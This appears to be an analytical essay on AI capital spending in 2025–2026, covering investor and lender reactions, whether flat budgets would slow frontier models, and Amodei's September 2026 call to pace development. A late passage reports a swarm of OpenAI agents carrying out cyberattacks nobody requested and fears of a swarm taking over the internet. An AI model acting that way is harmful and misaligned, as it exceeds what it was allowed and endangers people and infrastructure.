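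Each later capex figure is at least as high as the one before it, and some are far higher. Just before Meta's shares fell in October 2025, its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company's computing needs had "continued to expand meaningfully", according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Morningstar inferred from Meta's comments, in *Meta Earnings*, that capex would exceed $100 billion in 2026. The low end of Meta's January forecast was $115 billion.

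The table probably makes investors look more hostile to spending than they are. It lists only falls, and companies announce capex with their sales and profits, so some of the falls may have had other causes. On 29 January 2026, the day Microsoft fell 10%, Meta rose 10%, although it had just forecast that its capex would increase by at least 60%. Meta expected its sales to grow quickly, while growth at Microsoft's Azure cloud business had slowed slightly. Investors seem to have cared less about how much a company spent than about whether its revenue was keeping up.

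### The DeepSeek sell-off

Nvidia's fall in January 2025 was unusual because investors were reacting to a new AI model rather than to higher spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and said it had trained the underlying model very cheaply. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

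Meta's shares rose about 2% that day, which makes sense if cheaper models could save Meta money, but Meta didn't plan to spend less. Within two weeks, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than they had spent in 2024. The companies expected cheaper AI to be used more. The main buyers of chips did not cut their orders, even though the fall in share prices had begun with doubts about whether anyone needed so many.

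### Late October 2026

By the end of October 2026, five companies expected to spend as much as $828 billion on capital expenditure (capex) that year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Several banks expected AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

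Meta reported first, on 21 October. Its shares rose as much as 7% that evening but ended the next day down 7%. Revenue and adjusted earnings had beaten forecasts, so *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) suggests that investors were worried about the spending. Meta had raised the low end of its capital spending guidance, declined to give a figure for 2027, and said it would "continue investing aggressively".

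Shareholders also had legal costs to worry about. The Straits Times reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states, faced a separate $25 billion ruling in New Mexico, and warned of more legal trouble to come. Meta (2026) reports that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20% in a year, but the settlement probably explains much of that. The same results led to both a rise and a fall of about 7% in the share price within a day, so neither move is strong evidence of what shareholders thought about negative free cash flow.

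Alphabet's share-price fall on 29 October was the worst in its history as a public company and erased about $500 billion in value. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter and took in only $42.3 billion of cash from its operations. But its earnings were also much lower than expected, at $2.12 a share instead of about $3.01 (TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026)).

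Google's search business may have alarmed investors more than Alphabet's capital spending did. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter and below the 15% that analysts expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) describes a growing fear that AI is making searches less profitable, because people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. A shareholder with this fear might want Alphabet to spend more on AI, to build a new business as its old one shrinks.

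Amazon reported results that evening, and its shares fell about 7% in late trading. Its twelve-month free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, but it had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings. Microsoft's shares had risen about 4% in late trading the day before, although it planned to increase its quarterly capital spending to over $50 billion. It had beaten forecasts, and Azure's revenue had grown 48%.

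On Friday 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. The index fell 3.5%, bringing its loss for October to 6.7%, or about $2 trillion (trend.at, *US-Börsen tiefrot*, 2026). It briefly entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its peak, for the first time that year (Ehsan, *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction*, 2026).

Intel's shares fell 29%, far more than the index, after it gave a weak forecast because it expected to sell fewer chips for personal computers. International Business Times' *Intel plunges 29% as investors lose patience with costly AI spending* (2026) linked the day's losses to AI budgets. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, explain that the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive that it was hurting computer sales. AI spending was therefore partly to blame for Intel's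 fall because it raised costs for the computer makers that buy its chips, not because shareholders thought Intel was building too many data centres. The analyst Adam Crisafulli, quoted in CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*, called the period "one of the worst tech earnings seasons in memory".

### November and early December

Shares fell further after the midterm elections on 3 November, but results from CoreWeave, a neocloud, then revived the market for a while. Its quarterly revenue had grown 168%, to $3.7 billion, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it was "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave's shares rose 31% in a week, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026).

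Some investors lowered their long-term expectations. Thoelcke quotes Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who had projected $7 trillion of data-centre spending by 2030 and now thought it might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion. This was her projection, not a company's budget, and it wouldn't require companies to spend less than they do now, since four years at $828 billion a year would come to $3.3 trillion.

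Investors were still willing to fund AI directly. Anthropic's record public offering took place less than three weeks after the Nasdaq 100's trillion-dollar loss. AI shares remained weak for the rest of November, partly because of the scandal at Nvidia, and Cahn wrote of "carnage" on the last day of the month. The big spenders won't publish their next quarterly results until early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether the autumn's losses will affect their 2027 budgets.

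### Why large falls changed so little

Most of these companies can keep building for some time without their shareholders' help. Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, which would last almost ten years if its free cash flow stayed at minus $2.1 billion a quarter. This is a reason to ignore a one-day fall in the share price. But with an extra $50 billion of capex a year and no extra income, the money would last about 17 months.

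Managers also think building too little would be worse than building too much. Pichai said so in July 2024, and Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be better than reaching superintelligence late. Zuckerberg added that if Meta built too many data centres, it could slow construction until it needed more. On this view, managers should accept a falling share price in order to keep competing. It also means that any slowdown at Meta would probably come after it had built more computing power than it could use.

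Cloud companies have promised much of the new computing power to customers. In July 2026 Google Cloud had $514 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Alphabet had so little spare capacity that it was renting chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. CoreWeave's unfulfilled contracts were worth about $132 billion, ten times its expected revenue for the year. A company in this position can't cancel its data centres when its share price falls unless it breaks its contracts or rents the computing power elsewhere.

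These orders are already producing revenue. Google Cloud's sales more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to about $31 billion. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121%, and the company renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Managers can point to this growth when shareholders complain. But some of the largest customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money. If investors refused to fund Anthropic and OpenAI, cloud companies could lose orders, which would give their managers a much better reason to cut capex than a falling share price.

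Amazon and Microsoft kept spending without being controlled by their founders, so founder control is at most a partial explanation for the continued spending. Their shareholders could have tried to replace the directors when share prices fell, but they made no serious attempt. Most shareholders in these companies probably want them to win the AI race at a lower cost rather than drop out.

### Meta's non-voting shares

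Founder control may matter more as companies run out of their own cash, because selling ordinary shares gives votes to new owners. Meta decided in late 2025 that it would need outside capital, and selling its new non-voting Class C shares would not give votes to new owners. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg holds 60.6% of the votes but 13.4% of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

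Meta used to protect Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority by buying back ordinary shares. This helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013, but it used cash that Meta now wants for data centres. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of stock in 2025 and then stopped. It still pays employees in shares, worth $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and each new voting share slightly reduces his control.

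But Zuckerberg was far from losing his majority. He held 60.6% of the votes, so Meta could have increased the total number of votes by 21.2% before his share fell to half. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost majority control, which is around five years of capex at the 2026 rate. The new shares therefore remove a limit that Meta would not have reached for years. Zuckerberg also had personal reasons for wanting them, including the proposed wealth tax and his promise to fund his charity with Meta stock.

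The directors who negotiated the plan argued with him for months and at one point discussed resigning. Under the final terms, he can sell 20% of his new shares whenever he likes, but he must give up one voting share for each additional share he sells. If he starts with 100 voting and 100 non-voting shares, he can sell 20 non-voting shares and keep all his votes, which reduces his financial stake by a tenth.

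Giving every shareholder a Class C share doesn't itself raise money, and Meta hasn't announced a sale of new ones. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, argues that Meta will need to sell them and asks whether it can do so before Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI approach the same investors. Shareholders would still have some influence, because they could offer less for non-voting shares or buy another company's stock instead. New shares would also dilute Zuckerberg's claim on Meta's profits. But if he thought the data centres were worth that, other shareholders could no longer hope that raising money would gradually loosen his control, because the new shares carry no votes.

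### Microsoft, Tesla and CoreWeave

In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the calendar year by roughly $5 billion, or about 3%, to about $170 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the cut to the late arrival of some computing capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies, and said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft still planned to spend more in the next quarter than in the last.

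Tesla also cut its 2026 spending forecast that month, from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, for robots, driverless taxis, computing power and other projects. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that Tesla was using its capital efficiently and planned to fund capital spending mainly from its operating cash, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). This sounds much more like cost discipline than Microsoft's explanation did. Tesla had reasons to be careful, since its operating profit had fallen 56% in a year and Musk was considering merging it with SpaceX, which needs a lot of cash.

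But Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, and it still planned to have 400 megawatts of AI training capacity by the end of the year. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer at Karobaar Capital, wanted to know whether Tesla had moved the spending to a later quarter or was progressing more slowly than it had hoped. Even if the cut was deliberate, it may have had little effect on Musk's most capable models, because he develops those at SpaceX.

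Tesla's shares fell after it reported lower spending. They first rose 2% on the news that the company had generated cash instead of burning it, then fell to a 2% loss, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026). They were down 5% before trading opened the next morning (The News International's *Tesla drops as spending cuts raise questions about AI and robotics plans* (2026)). Ryan Lee of Direxion, which sells funds linked to Tesla, thought the lower capital spending suggested less of an "all-in" approach to AI than people expected from Musk. Tesla's high share price depends on products that hardly earn anything yet, so its shareholders have more reason than most to worry about lost growth. Still, the reaction gave managers at other companies little reason to think that cutting an AI budget would please the market.

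In November 2025, CoreWeave made a much larger cut, lowering its capex forecast for that year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion because another company was late in finishing a data centre where CoreWeave was going to install its chips. It expected to spend more than twice as much in 2026, so it had not decided to build less. Its shares fell 16%, which again suggests that investors were more upset by lost growth than relieved by lower spending.

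Such shortages have probably held down capex more than shareholders have. According to Thoelcke, Giordano Albertazzi, who runs Vertiv, a supplier of power and cooling equipment, names electricity, permits and skilled workers among the limits on construction. Spending below plan is therefore stronger evidence of a retreat from AI if the company has also cancelled orders or lowered its targets for computing power. Neither Microsoft nor CoreWeave presented its lower figure as a retreat from AI.

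### Do lenders restrain spending more than shareholders?

Lenders can stop a data centre by refusing a loan, which a neocloud often needs before it can buy the chips. Shareholders have no equivalent power, and Alphabet kept its budget after losing 13% of its value in a day. Tighter loan terms can also halve construction. If a neocloud has $1 billion of its own and lenders will cover 80% of the cost of new capacity, it can build $5 billion worth. If lenders become nervous and will cover only 60%, it can build $2.5 billion worth.

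Many neocloud loans also limit what the borrower can build. CoreWeave has often borrowed against particular contracts. A customer agrees to rent computing power for several years, CoreWeave draws on the loan as it buys the chips, and the customer's payments help repay it. If CoreWeave fails to pay, the lenders can take the chips. These lenders have little reason to fund a data centre that has no customers yet.

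This restrains speculative building but leaves the main decision to the customer. If Meta or Microsoft signs a contract for more computing power, lenders can fund the data centre because they trust that customer to pay. In November 2026 CoreWeave was still losing money but planned to raise at least $4 billion through a high-grade loan, which is one that lenders consider fairly safe. It could hardly get such terms based on its own finances, so the loan presumably depends on a customer with better ones.

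Lenders had generally been making it easier to build AI infrastructure. CoreWeave paid about 9.6 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on a large loan in 2023, but only 4 points above it on one in 2025. That difference saves $56 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Lenders also had less reason in late 2026 to fear that old chips would become worthless, because CoreWeave's rental prices for some older Nvidia models had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Morgan Stanley expected companies worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before.

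Oracle is much larger than a neocloud but also depends on outside money. In June 2026 it planned to raise nearly $40 billion from lenders and shareholders in its next fiscal year, equal to about two-fifths of its capex. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell said in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026) that this left Oracle "more at the mercy of markets" than its richer rivals. By mid-November its share price had fallen 34% since the start of the year, so it would have to issue about 52% more shares to raise the same amount.

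So far this has made Oracle's expansion more expensive without stopping it. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, more than its target of $50 billion. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl, which had helped fund other Oracle data centres, decided not to back a $10 billion site in Michigan. Press reports said that lenders had asked for stricter terms. Oracle said that the site's developer had chosen a different partner, and the project continued.

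Lenders would have more power if many of them doubted the same customer. OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave under contracts worth many times what it has earned so far. If lenders stopped believing that it could pay, they could refuse to fund data centres for it while still funding identical ones for Meta. That would affect a developer of frontier models much more directly than a fall in Microsoft's share price. It would also give Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft an advantage, because they can pay for far more of their computing power themselves.

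## Would lower spending slow the most advanced models?

If shareholders or lenders persuaded AI companies to spend less, the best models might improve more slowly. That would depend on how much of the models' progress comes from computing power, or compute, and on which computers the companies gave up.

Frontier models have improved while their training compute has grown very fast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates this growth at about five times a year for the models that use the most compute. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Most of this growth has to come from higher spending, because chips improve much more slowly. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that the growth will last until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might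 not.

### Effective compute

Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by using it more efficiently. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by efficiency. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds a training method that needs only a third as much computing power for the same result, its effective compute increases sixfold.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At those rates, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year.

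Now suppose a developer spends the same amount on compute every year. It still gets more computing for its money because chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* puts that improvement at about 1.3 times a year, but this example uses 1.4 to avoid exaggerating the slowdown. Effective compute then grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year.

Each tenfold increase in effective compute brings roughly the same gain in capability, whether the developer starts from a little compute or a lot. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, shows this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure that implies about 15 extra points on the index for each tenfold increase. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7. Capability therefore rises with the logarithm of effective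 compute. Although 4.2 is almost two-thirds lower than 12, its logarithm is only 42% lower, so progress is 42% slower.

Flat budgets would probably slow improvements in algorithms too, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on the same computers. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, and progress would be 59% slower.

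| | Growth in compute | Improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Slowdown | Time needed for a year's former progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets keep growing | 4 | 3 | 12 | None | 12 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms unaffected | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 42% | 21 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms slow somewhat | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 59% | 29 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms slow as much as compute | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 76% | 49 months |

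If chips improved only 1.3 times a year, the slowdowns of 42% and 59% would become 45% and 62%.

The drop from three times to two is a guess, but a reasonable one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI progress on the assumption that a developer needs four times as much research compute to double its pace, which means that pace grows with the square root of compute. After one year of flat budgets, our developer has 1.4 times its original compute instead of 4 times, or 35% of what it would have had, so research would go at about 59% of its former pace. For algorithms alone, improvement would fall from three times a year to about 1.9. The slowdown would get worse the longer budgets stayed flat, with improvement falling to about 1.5 times a year after a second flat year.

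### Forecasts of the delay

The last row of the table follows a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, that predicts the time horizon of future AI. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI can complete in 50% of attempts. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizons doubled every seven months.

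Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. Compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates must stay in proportion, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing at its usual rate, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

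They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, OpenAI's compute would keep growing at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

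These delays are long for a scenario in which compute never stops growing, but the evidence for the model is thin. To check it, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used the same methods at every size. Time horizons rose with compute about as the model predicts. The results also showed signs of diminishing returns at the largest sizes, which would make the delays longer. Including these diminishing returns raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

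*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fits other statistical models to METR's data and questions how useful time horizons are for measuring capability. The difference between two forecast dates is therefore more informative than either date.

The forecast's most important assumption is that compute, not the number of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems could do enough research to speed up progress without more compute, the forecast would no longer apply.

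### Spending on other projects

A technology company can cut its AI budget without taking any computers from its frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's share in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier team 1 million and xAI 0.6 million, for a total of 6.1 million out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Much of the rest is used for smaller developers' work, image and video generation, robotics and social media recommendation systems.

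Alphabet owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. About half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and the rest went to DeepMind and other uses such as video recommendations. Meta used about half of its compute for recommendations and advertising, according to outside estimates from mid-2025, although it has since moved towards frontier models. Either company could therefore make a large cut to its AI spending without affecting its frontier team.

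It isn't obvious that companies would cut their most advanced models last. Recommendation systems and cloud customers bring in money now, while a frontier model may not for years, so a manager who cared only about returns might cut the frontier team first. But Zuckerberg kept paying for the metaverse while he cut other things, and he now puts AI first. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to cut instead, so they would have to choose between spending on their customers and spending on their research.

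### Moving compute between customers and research

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and serving users. In 2024 R&D had the larger share, at about $5 billion, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion for serving users. Epoch AI cites reports of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's R&D in 2025 and implies about $2.7 billion for serving customers.

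Developers have some room to protect research when spending falls. If a company uses 50 computers for research and 50 to serve users, and then loses 25, it can take all 25 from those serving users and do as much research as before. OpenAI could start by reducing the computing it provides to the roughly 95% of ChatGPT users who don't pay.

Taking computers from paying customers is harder because the company loses revenue when it most needs it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If investors stopped funding Anthropic, its revenue could pay for about as much compute as it already has, but not for the growth it plans. Research brings in nothing until the next model is ready, so a developer that needed cash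 quickly might move computers from research to serving customers.

Anthropic would have a strong reason not to do that for long. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Developers can also choose which research to cut. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI could in principle have halved its R&D compute and still trained every model it released that year. The cut would have hurt later models,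 because their designers would have had fewer experiments to learn from.

Cancelling one research project does little to slow a developer that keeps its computers, because it can quickly switch them to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure computers. In the following week, the number of chips used for research on Astra-class models fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models took up about 85% of the compute this freed.

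### Data centres already built

A fall in spending takes time to reduce the available compute, because companies keep the chips they have already bought. Todd calls much of the growth in compute "baked in" by past investment and thinks a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, new advances might have persuaded investors to come back.

If companies stopped increasing their yearly spending on AI chips, growth in compute would slow sharply but not stop immediately. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the stock was 1 at the start of that year and 3 at the end, companies added 2. If they then spend the same amount every year, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, they add 2.6 in the first year. The stock reaches 5.6, which is 1.9 times its previous size. It grows 1.6 times in the second year and 1.5 times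 in the third, assuming no chips wear out.

The leading developers could avoid the slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. If they started from 20%, they could quadruple their compute in the first year of a spending freeze by raising their share to 43%. To quadruple it again in the second year, they would need more compute than the world would have.

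Epoch AI expects a similar limit even without a freeze. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their share can't rise much further, so their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Quadrupling compute every year would then require companies to more than double their capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. So part of any slowdown might happen in a few years anyway, and investors might mainly make it happen sooner.

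Developers could also use more of the computing power they already rent for training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though companies kept building data centres, so Epoch AI points out that training runs could grow quickly again. Construction has continued since. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system has about 160 times as much computing power.

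Some developers have enough cash to continue through a market fall. Anthropic had $131 billion before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, who attributes its $80 billion loss to revaluing notes as its share price rose, not to spending. With about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, it would have nearly $250 billion. But Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, more than twice that amount, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can probably withstand a bad year in the stock market, but it will need much more revenue or outside money to carry out its plans.

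### Better algorithms

Developers would keep improving their algorithms even if they had no new computers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match one measure of GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

DeepSeek is the best-known recent example. The company said the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computation needed. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total R&D compute cost would have been $25 million to $58 million. That is around 1% or less of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

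Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement each year, with a margin of error from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and notes that models would keep getting better even if training compute stayed fixed. The faster algorithms improve, the less a spending freeze matters. If they improve sixfold each year and the freeze doesn't affect that rate, flat budgets slow progress by 33%, compared with 42% in the original example.

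*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that how much a better algorithm helps can depend on how many computers the developer has, contrary to what that calculation assumes. It tested the main improvements of recent years on small models and measured a combined gain of about 8 times, whereas an earlier study had estimated 22,000 times for a decade of progress. Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves only modestly on its predecessor in a small model, but by about 350 times at the largest training budgets of 2023.

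If most good ideas work like this, developers need more and more compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each new algorithm helps only once a developer has enough compute to use it. In that case, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, however skilled the researchers were.

They also offer an explanation under which flat budgets would restrict progress less. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If they expected flat budgets, they could look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed number of computers. DeepSeek did this when it had fewer chips than its American rivals, so better algorithms would probably offset some of the effect of lower spending, although it is hard to say how much.

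### Other developers

When one company spends less, another can get more computing power. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The rent for AI chips had also risen by about 30% in 2026 because so many companies wanted them. If some of those companies withdrew, their rivals would get the cheap computing that Nesov warned about.

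OpenAI, which is still private, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. It can keep spending as long as its private backers and lenders support it, even while shareholders drive down the stock of its publicly traded rivals. But it would struggle to keep raising money if shares in similar companies stayed low, because its backers eventually want to sell their stakes at a profit.

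Governments could also pay for AI development if investors would not, as one of Remmelt's readers expected the United States to do. Falling share prices would then slow the development of the most advanced models much less.

Chinese companies already build capable models on small budgets. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year Denain and Wu studied, and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax. Companies behind the frontier can save money by copying what works. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which MiniMax could use to train its own models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that the best models' capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

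Because companies can copy the leader, it is hard to keep an existing capability away from others by cutting spending in the United States. But a company can't overtake the leader by copying alone. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would catch up and then have to pay for more of their own experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, and found that MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not. With only three companies to compare, it is still unclear how much copying saves.

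If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cut back at once, most of the companies still spending freely would have fewer chips and less experience building the most advanced models.

### AI systems that do AI research

Using AI in AI research could eventually do the most to offset lower spending. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to OpenAI. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. People still set the priorities, and an agent's workday is not necessarily as useful as a person's. But if agents kept improving, a developer could do more research without hiring anyone or borrowing more money from investors.

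Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would keep accelerating without more computers or staff. They estimate that a developer needs about 15% more effective compute to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that algorithms improve roughly in proportion to research effort. So if a one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive, the developer gains the next point sooner than the last.

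The best available estimate is below that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think each point has been adding more than it used to. They don't rule out that the gain per point will cross the threshold soon.

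Below the threshold, AI systems that do research partly offset a slowdown, but progress still depends on adding computers or people. Above it, a freeze in spending would no longer stop progress from accelerating. A freeze would therefore slow progress more if it came before developers reached the threshold, and it might also delay their reaching it.

AI systems that do research need a lot of compute, both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A developer that lost half its computers would have to run fewer agents or fewer experiments. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may limit it more as AI removes other obstacles. Progress may also be limited because some research steps have to happen one after another. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a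 July 2026 report arguing that this could delay very rapid progress even after AI has automated the research.

### Which cuts would matter

Small cuts would hardly matter. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by about 3%. At the growth rates in the worked example, a developer that had 3% less compute than planned but then resumed its usual growth would fall only four or five days behind. Losing half its compute would set it back a little over three months, and losing 90% would set it back about 11 months. These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the usual rate, which becomes less plausible as the cut gets larger.

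A lasting change in spending growth matters more than a single cut. Each year of flat budgets would delay progress by about five months if algorithms keep improving at their current rate, or seven if that rate slows to two times a year. Three flat years would put a developer 15 to 21 months behind. If spending froze for only a few months, developers could still use the data centres they had already ordered, and investors might return before the models were noticeably affected.

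To slow the most advanced models, the cuts would also have to reach research. Alphabet could cancel data centres meant for cloud customers without delaying Gemini, its main AI model, and OpenAI could limit free use of ChatGPT to keep computers available for experiments. The clearest signs of a cut to research would be a developer using less compute for it, or cancelling rental contracts that no rival takes over.

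If lenders and shareholders refused to give OpenAI and Anthropic new funding for several years, the most advanced models would probably improve more slowly, unless Google, Meta and xAI took over the computers the two companies could no longer afford.

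## How markets reacted to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies agreed with him. Nobody has asked shareholders to vote on a pause, but their trades on Monday, when markets reopened, and in the following weeks should give some sign of whether they would welcome one.

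### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. That swarm did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar one could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

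He wanted every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The companies would need their governments' help, because some of this coordination could be legally difficult. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

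Amodei called for a slowdown rather than a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast. In November, he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

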